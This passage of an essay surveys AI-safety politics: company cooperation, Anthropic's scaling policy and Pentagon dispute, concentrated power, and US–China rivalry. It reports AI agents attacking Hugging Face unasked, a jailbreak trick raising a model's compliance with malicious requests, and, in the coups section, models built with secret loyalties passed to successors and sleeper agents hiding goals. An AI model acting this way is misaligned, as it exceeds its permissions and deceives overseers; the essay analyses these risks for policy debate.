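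The comparison is loose, because the surveys cover the two communities and not the staff of these organizations, and some rationalists do work at AI companies. Still, opinions about the difficulty of alignment predict the split much better. Having careful engineers in charge helps if careful engineering can make advanced AI safe, but if nobody knows how to make it safe, a careful company reaches the same disaster as a careless one.

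### Access, pay and friendship

Much of 80,000 Hours' case for jobs at leading AI companies is that safety researchers can get stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators there than they could outside. If researchers take the jobs for this access, we should expect some to leave when a company withholds it. In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, resigned over a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised 20 percent of its computing power to the team's work but reportedly never provided it. Koehler (2024) wrote in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that recent events had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about jobs at such companies, though it still thought some people should take them.

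Money probably explains why people stay at AI companies better than why they joined. Technical salaries are high, and the companies often reward employees, partly in equity, for staying through the first few years. Until May 2024, OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused could lose their equity. 80,000 Hours advises readers to keep savings and friends outside the company, so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success.

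But equity can't explain the decision that began this cooperation, Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Personal ties might explain it. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She and Karnofsky are now married, and she is Anthropic's president. When 80,000 Hours links to an article by Karnofsky on how AI companies can reduce risks, it discloses that she owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

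Open Philanthropy also disclosed the household and the engagement, and said that informal relationships would help it communicate with OpenAI. Such ties may explain why it partnered with OpenAI and not DeepMind, though OpenAI approached it first. They may also explain why people around Open Philanthropy trust Anthropic so much more than Yudkowsky's circle does. They don't explain why so many later recruits, most of whom had never met the Amodeis, also chose to cooperate. For them, access is the more likely reason, and a good salary probably made the choice easier.

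### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the pledge to pause. Karnofsky, whom Open Philanthropy had sent to OpenAI's board nine years earlier, led the rewrite.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic can't put adequate safeguards in place | Pause development and deployment | No pledge to pause |
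| If competitors are less careful | Anthropic could lower its safeguards, under a clause in a footnote | Anthropic adopts stronger safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead |
| Protection against theft by governments | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | System cards | Also a list of nonbinding safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months |

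Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous, and by the time a slower laboratory trial was finished, more powerful models were available. Second, one company couldn't achieve some of the strictest security measures alone. Third, the political climate had turned against regulation, so other companies were unlikely to have to match its restraint. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *Time* that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

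This reasoning counts against the political explanation, at least as an account of what Anthropic now believes. If Anthropic trusted markets to reward caution, it would not complain that markets punish caution, or regret that governments had done so little. The remedy fits expert self-government better, since Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But a company that only wanted to keep selling its products would have made the same change.

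Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first, mainly because it dropped the pledge to pause, but liked it more after a closer look. They thought the risk reports and published safety goals helped make up for the loss, and they preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they worried less than other critics, partly because they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They also argued that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company with candor but thought it had basically given up on hard commitments.

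### From one company's restraint to everyone's

In July 2026, employees of rival companies jointly warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. Because no company or country could easily slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace, though they did not yet ask for a slowdown.

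The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* counted more than 1,200 signatories. They included Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing AI and hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

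The request itself is hard to reconcile with a simple belief that companies can govern themselves, though some signatories' comments come closer to that view. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, hoped that companies would begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools of governance wouldn't become sprawling or excessive.

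The letter suggests that many employees remain worried about AI after years of good pay, which is some evidence against the fear that working at an AI company inevitably makes people stop worrying. It doesn't prove that equity has no influence on the people who hold it, because a slowdown that applies to every company leaves the leading ones in the lead.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes AI more capable. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps:

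- AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared using them for that research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

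Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. This is how Amodei had said the race to the top would work. The second step instead asks governments to help competitors limit how fast they compete. Even the evaluators have a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks.

Some people took the essay for marketing, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible share sale. Warning that a product might be out of control would be unlikely to help sell shares, but a company near the front could gain from limits on the pace of development that also hold back its challengers.

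By November, Amodei was proposing federal legislation. His outline would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He wanted states to be able to pass stricter rules in most areas and courts to keep their existing power to hold companies liable. He wrote that no one should trust large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution". He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

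Meanwhile, the evaluators had started work. Mowshowitz reports that companies were giving them some access, but less than an employee would have, to protect their intellectual property.

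## How does the field think about concentrated power?

Early writing on AI safety often treated a single dominant actor as a possible route to safety, since an actor without rivals has no reason to rush. In the past few years, many people in the field have come to see such an actor as a danger in itself. Political labels in the field changed little over that time, so events probably explain the shift better than politics does. Politics seems to have more influence on which kind of power a person fears.

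### Whose power?

Liberals fear rulers whom nobody can check. They rely on courts, elections, a free press and officials who can refuse illegal orders, and they want these limits on anyone who governs, including people they voted for. Libertarians fear the state in particular, because customers can leave a company, but a government can tax and imprison people without their consent. The left fears corporations, which can use their wealth to escape voters' control. The AI Now Institute's complaint about Big Tech belongs to the left's tradition, as does the TESCREAL critique's charge that the builders of AGI are centralizing power.

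These fears lead people to favor different policies. Someone who mainly fears corporations would be reassured by a federal agency that licensed advanced AI, but the same agency would alarm someone who mainly fears the state. A liberal would want to know who could overrule it. Since the field recruits from communities with many left-liberals and a libertarian minority, its members probably disagree about which concentrations of power are most dangerous.

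### One actor as a route to safety

The oldest term in this debate is "singleton", which Nick Bostrom introduced for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) specified that this agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces. People inside a singleton could still pursue very different goals, as they do in a liberal democracy.

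All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Two countries in an arms race may both want to stop, but neither can trust the other to do so. An authority above them could stop both. Bostrom thought a singleton could also prevent a wasteful race to colonize space. A singleton that formed early enough could keep one state or group from using superintelligence to take everything for itself.

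Bostrom also warned that a bad singleton might use surveillance and mind control to stay in power forever. When one state among many goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbors can overtake it or intervene, and better-run countries give its reformers a model. None of these remedies would exist under a singleton. He still thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

Later proposals relied more on the advantages of concentrated power. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the first team to align a powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act" that stopped everyone else from building an unaligned one. He illustrated this with a machine that destroys the world's graphics chips. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Miotti later founded ControlAI.

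The reasoning behind these ideas has more to do with probability than with politics, which may help explain why one of them came out of the community with more libertarians. To use invented numbers, if each AI project had an independent 5 percent chance of killing everyone, ten projects would together carry a risk of about 40 percent. Someone who believed this could prefer a monopoly even if they distrusted the monopolist. But the calculation leaves out what the monopolist does after succeeding.

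### AI-enabled coups

The most detailed work on that omission is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford with close ties to effective altruism. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that advanced AI could replace these people with systems that obey one person.

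This AI would outperform top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one project might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of it. The copies could work around the clock and do as much work as 5 to 50 billion people.

Leaders could openly demand that these systems be loyal to them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

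A chief executive who had replaced his staff with obedient AI could also order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into its successor, until one controlled military systems. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their goals until they can act on them, though only as demonstrations.

A small group could also keep the strongest AI to itself and use it to invent weapons or take over the army's existing robots. The group wouldn't need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

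Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper, discussed how a takeover could happen in an interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025). Plotters could turn an existing military against the state, a private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

Forethought's main proposals would keep any one person from having sole control:

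- Developers write rules against assisting coups into the documents that define how a model should behave, and into their contracts with governments.
- Developers audit their models for secret loyalties and have several independent groups test whether the models follow the rules.
- AI companies protect their models against their own senior executives as well as against outsiders.
- Several independent parties get access to the most powerful capabilities.
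- Governments buy military AI from more than one provider, and no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.
- Governments avoid merging AI development into one central project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

The last proposal is nearly the opposite of the case for a single consortium. The proposals as a whole are traditional liberal remedies that apply to presidents, generals and chief executives.

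Forethought concedes that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these safeguards. It replies that no single person could remove certain ones, such as outside oversight, and that people are most likely to agree on limits before they know who would benefit from breaking them. The point about timing seems right, but the company or government with the largest lead has the least reason to agree to limits.

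Some people in AI safety may regard human coups as a distraction from AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that such a coup could itself lead to AI takeover, because anyone who attempts one has to trust AI to seize power and can't easily use people to supervise it. A misaligned system could then keep the power. If so, preventing coups also reduces the risk of AI takeover, the concern that first brought most people to the field.

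### Losing power without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could also lose control of society without anyone taking it from them. Companies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens content, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs.

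Each loss makes the next more likely. People without wages have less money to spend, so companies pay less attention to what they want. The companies that remain profitable can then lobby for laws that suit them. This process doesn't require hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing it will take research, international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

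*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But citizens who were losing their incomes would still have votes for a while and could use them to shut down data centers. They would have to recognize the problem early, though, and a slow decline that makes many goods cheaper might not provoke much resistance.

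The argument doesn't fit neatly into any of the political traditions. The left has long said that competition pushes even well-meaning owners to harm people, and Kulveit and colleagues extend a similar argument to states and cultures. Liberal checks on rulers would do little to prevent this kind of harm, because there may be no ruler causing it.

### Do safety rules concentrate power?

Some critics think the field's proposals would produce the concentration of power it fears. They object most to limits on open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and modify. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the free AI course provider fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that if only a few licensed companies can use the full versions of powerful models, they gain an enormous advantage over everyone else.

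The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call policies that limit who can have powerful AI "nonproliferation". They argue that as training gets cheaper, more people can afford it, so enforcing these policies requires increasing surveillance. The few companies that remain face less competition, and when thousands of products depend on the same model, one flaw affects all of them. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the defenses around AI, such as email filters that can catch a phishing message regardless of which model wrote it.

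Recent events give the critics some support. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to only about 50 partners. Two months later, the US Commerce Department reportedly ordered the company to keep foreigners from using two newer models, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer until the government lifted the order on June 30. Harris and Cho describe both decisions in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Whatever the security reasons, a company or an official could decide who had access to some of the world's most capable AI, whereas neither can switch off a model that people have already downloaded.

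Open release can spread power because developers give up control of their models, but the usual objection is that this also makes the models dangerous. If a model turns out to help people make biological weapons, its developer can't recall it, and users can train away its safeguards. Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. They suggested that developers could spread influence in other ways, such as giving outside researchers access and letting the public take part in decisions.

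A second reply is that being able to download the same model doesn't give people equal power. The billions of AI workers in Forethought's scenario would need vast data centers, which only a few companies and governments own. An open model would help both a student and a would-be dictator, but the dictator could run many more copies of it.

The objection that AI safety policies concentrate power is stronger against some policies than others. A worldwide monopoly would concentrate power by design, and licensing might do so by keeping out small competitors. A disclosure law such as California's SB 53 leaves anyone free to build or release a model. People also disagree about the objection because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and remain under human control, so they see little reason to accept the drawbacks of a monopoly. Someone who expects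 a downloadable model to be able to kill millions of people will accept much greater drawbacks to prevent that.

### Buterin's decentralized alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and has given heavily to the Future of Life Institute, tried to take both dangers seriously. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", where "d" stands for defensive or decentralized and "acc" for acceleration. People would speed up technologies such as air filtration against pandemics, more secure software and tools for checking claims online, which protect them without putting anyone in charge. If attacks became harder, society would have less need for a central authority to prevent them.

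Buterin also ran nine informal polls on Twitter. In every one, most respondents said they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years than let a company, government or international body monopolize it. His audience is not typical of the public, but the result suggests that people who distrust central power may accept a slowdown if it applies to everyone.

In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin proposed liability rules first, and a temporary cut in the world's computing power if those were not enough. AI chips would need fresh authorization every week from several international bodies. The authorization would work for all chips or none, so officials couldn't shut down a rival and keep their own machines running. This answers one libertarian objection to a pause, that officials could use the power to stop AI to favor their friends. The plan still requires governments to control how companies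 make chips. And d/acc would fail if AI made attacks easier faster than people could build defenses.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense in 2026 made much of this theory a practical question. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked about this use, and officials began to worry that the company might try to limit what they did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The officials asked AI companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes".

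Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its AI: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to the surveillance on principle. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would offer little protection until the law addressed this.

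His objection to the weapons was mostly technical. He thought they might one day be critical for national defense, but that current AI was too unreliable to power them. He also said that without proper oversight they couldn't be trusted to show the judgment of professional troops, an objection closer to Forethought's worry about soldiers who never refuse.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that "operate without human involvement", according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). This left room for disagreement because Pentagon policy requires human judgment over the use of force, but a commander can satisfy it by deciding when and where to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets.

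Parnell's main argument was that the Pentagon would "not let ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, in words quoted by Common Dreams. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belonged to the military, and said its two exceptions concerned broad categories of use.

On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

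| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. §3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticism and gave it no chance to respond | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to block military tasks |
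| Effect | Permanently blocks this designation and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all business ties | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defense work |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she found that the Pentagon had instead tried to make a public example of Anthropic, and that Anthropic had no hidden access to models in national security systems. She also noted that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he declared it a risk.

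The Washington judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

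On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

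The same day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. But its annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, so the government's power to punish a leading AI company seems to have limits.

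Both Anthropic and the Pentagon could claim to oppose concentrated power. Anthropic kept contract terms of the kind Forethought recommends when the government wanted them removed. But the Pentagon worried that a private company could shape what military AI would and wouldn't do, and Forethought also considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties. A libertarian can defend Anthropic's right to set its terms and the government's right to buy elsewhere, but would have trouble defending the blacklist. Someone on the left might oppose the surveillance and still dislike leaving the decision to a corporation.

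OpenAI's contracts suggest that Anthropic's limits may not have been the Pentagon's only objection. OpenAI says its contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon accepted similar terms from OpenAI, it may have objected more to Anthropic's public defiance, or to how Anthropic would enforce its terms. The exact wording of the two companies' terms could also differ in ways that matter.

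### Politics or events?

The field's interest in concentrated power dates back to at least 2005, when Bostrom described a permanent dictatorship. Altman and Musk later founded OpenAI partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". Because the interest is this old, its recent growth must have a newer cause. Effective altruists moved slightly from the left toward the center between 2022 and 2024, but that shift is unlikely to have made them more afraid of presidents and billionaires.

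Several events are better candidates. Altman's return to OpenAI in late 2023, after its board had fired him, showed that formal checks on an AI company could fail within days. AI models also became more capable and better at following instructions, which made it more urgent to ask whose instructions they would follow. Trump then won the 2024 election. *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in the month he took office, too early to respond to much that he did as president, but Forethought's paper followed three months later. The dispute with the Pentagon came too late to start the trend, though it gave the field a real case to argue about.

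Politics could still have affected how people read these events. Proposals for licensing and a central AI project were prominent in 2023, when a Democrat was president. Warnings about heads of state became more prominent under a Republican whom fewer than one in ten Astral Codex Ten readers view favorably. The same shift would have happened if people in the field just trusted government more when their own side ran it. A survey could test this by asking them whether they would trust a licensing agency under a president from each party, but nobody seems to have run one.

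Partisanship alone does not seem to explain the critics' concern about concentrated power. Howard and Buterin warned about it in 2023, under a Democratic president, because Altman and others had begun to propose licensing and central control. Forethought's paper also discusses chief executives as much as presidents, and its safeguards would constrain either political party.

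## Is the field cosmopolitan or hawkish on China?

The field includes both cosmopolitans and China hawks. People close to effective altruism have written some of the best-known arguments for American superiority in AI, while others in the same circles want the United States and China to halt the race together. They disagree mainly about how dangerous advanced AI is and whether China would keep an agreement, and much less about whose lives matter.

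### How a cosmopolitan can take sides

Singer's pond argument implies that a stranger in Chengdu matters as much as a neighbor in Chicago, so someone who accepts it has no reason to want the United States to win a contest for its own sake. Yet Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at the FTX Future Fund before joining OpenAI's superalignment team, wrote in 2024 that "the United States must win" the race to superintelligence. Dario Amodei, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, has long campaigned to keep advanced chips out of China.

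Neither of them argues that American lives matter more. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with superintelligence could replace police and soldiers with obedient robots and never lose power. Chinese citizens would live under that dictatorship too. He says he believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and he trusts societies that can experiment and correct their mistakes.

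Whether this justifies a race depends on how bad a person thinks two disasters would be, which they can judge without favoring any nationality. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing raises the chance of human extinction from 10 to 15 percent but cuts the chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship from 20 to 10 percent. A person should then favor racing if they think the dictatorship would be more than half as bad as extinction, and oppose it if they think it would be less than half as bad.

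The argument also assumes that the United States would use its lead for everyone's benefit. Foreigners can't vote in American elections, and if no rival could resist the United States, it would have little need to listen to them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance gave the field another reason to doubt this assumption. A cosmopolitan can accept all of Aschenbrenner's claims about the Chinese Communist Party and still not want any government to have that much power.

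### A clue from the defense budget

No large survey of the field seems to have included a question about China. The nearest clue is a small poll on American politics in which an effective altruist asked others whether to cut the US defense budget. Forty-seven percent were strongly in favor and 29 percent strongly against. On most other issues, respondents either broadly agreed or were split between supporters and the undecided.

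The poll had only 17 respondents. Ten came from the EA Forum, six came from a Twitter group chat, and the last was the pollster, who opposed cuts. The percentages represent eight supporters and five opponents, so opponents would have been ahead if two supporters had switched sides.

The question is also a poor measure of attitudes to China. One reader thought the pollster's argument for keeping the military budget relied partly on China's rise, but someone could want cuts because they think the Pentagon wastes money or that the money would save more lives if spent on malaria nets. That person might still support chip controls, which cost taxpayers little. The poll is weak evidence that effective altruists disagree about military power and almost no evidence about which side is larger.

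### The case for a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, predicts AGI as early as 2027, according to Lawfare, a national security site. Lawfare also says he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people in the war, and at least 20,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. The leader might even be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them.

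He also thought China could catch up. It had built about as much new electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and it could steal American algorithms because AI companies guarded them badly.

People worried about AI safety are most drawn to his argument that a large lead would leave time for safety work. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it controlled its systems, while a country two months ahead would be too afraid of losing to stop. He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful" because governments that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also understand that a few months' lead could decide the contest, so each would be tempted to break the agreement and would expect the other to do the same. He would rather have an alliance of democracies win first and then offer other countries the benefits of AI if they accept safety rules, as the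 United States did with nuclear power.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, makes a more moderate version of the case in *2028* (2026), which argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon. Anthropic mainly fears that AI will let authoritarian governments automate repression. It avoids calling the competition a "race" because it expects no finish line. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks the talks will go best if the United States is far ahead.

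Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures support the claim that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous, but they don't establish that an American lead would be safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, an American company.

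Amodei would also limit what democracies do with their advantage. According to The Decoder, the central demand of his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Within that limit, he favors using it to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside." Critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. The company does gain when its Chinese rivals can't buy chips, so its statements about China deserve the same caution as any firm's case for restricting its competitors.

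### Deterrence, a treaty or dialogue

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that any country close to superintelligence would provoke its rivals into sabotage, from hacking to missile strikes on data centers. If a lead of a few months could let one country disarm another, the country that is behind has a reason to attack while it still can. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the threat of sabotage could keep every country from trying to dominate the others. They therefore oppose a crash program like the Manhattan Project, but they still want the United States to compete and to keep AI chips away from terrorists and hostile states.

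Deterrence works best when each side can see what the other is doing, and satellites can't show how well a model is learning the way they can show a missile silo. A government might bomb a harmless data center or fail to notice a dangerous one. The strategy also relies on threats that could start a war between nuclear powers, so it would be an odd permanent arrangement for people who want to reduce catastrophic risk. It is more persuasive as a prediction of how governments would behave if one of them tried to carry out Aschenbrenner's plan.

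MIRI would rather have the United States and China both stop moving toward superintelligence. In 2025 its researchers drafted an international agreement in which the two countries would lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them, so the members wouldn't have to trust one another. MIRI concedes that governments don't yet have the political will to sign.

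MIRI and Aschenbrenner disagree about treaties largely because they disagree about whether the first country to build superintelligence could control it. Aschenbrenner thinks it probably could, which makes cheating on a treaty attractive. MIRI thinks the superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain by cheating and would have good reason to help catch other cheaters. But the treaty needs both the US and China to be convinced, because a government that thought it could control superintelligence would still be tempted to cheat.

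Some researchers have tried to build agreement among scientists first. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants proposed red lines for AI, such as a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, publishes reports in English on what Chinese researchers, companies and officials are doing about it.

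Scientists can't commit their governments to anything, but they can agree in advance on which behavior would be alarming, so that officials have a text to work from if they decide to negotiate. This approach requires very little and is compatible with all the others. Anthropic, for example, wants both a large American lead and safety talks.

### What separates the camps

The politics of the two communities could explain part of the hawkish position. Left-liberals and libertarians both dislike dictatorship, so they will be receptive to warnings about the Chinese Communist Party. But MIRI draws on the same communities and reached the opposite conclusion. The split follows beliefs about whether anyone could control superintelligence more closely than it follows political labels, as did the dispute over working with AI companies.

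Financial interests and the wish to persuade policymakers may also encourage hawkish language about China. Aschenbrenner planned to invest on the basis of his forecast, and Anthropic sells AI. Advocates who want Washington to listen have a reason to talk about China, because both American parties treat it as a rival. Nobody seems to have measured how often people in the field adopt hawkish language for tactical reasons.

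Most ordinary members probably fall between the extremes. Voters in the small LessWrong poll on slowing AI favored a worldwide pause, which would have to include China, but not a pause by one country.

### How chip export controls work

Export controls are the one China policy that hawks and many supporters of a slowdown both favor. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and can refuse it. It rates chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The rules also apply to chips made abroad with American technology, and separate controls cover the machines that make advanced chips.

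The government has revised the controls repeatedly since 2022. The table draws on Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Began a series of restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | Restricted exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China |
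| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| November 2026 | Required licenses for chips in foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

The latest rule responds to a gap in the earlier ones. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, but they seemed able to rent them legally in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, which surprised many of the companies involved.

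The new license requirement starts at computing power equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Leading companies train their models on far more than that. The limit applies across linked data centers, so a customer can't avoid it by dividing its work among several sites. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

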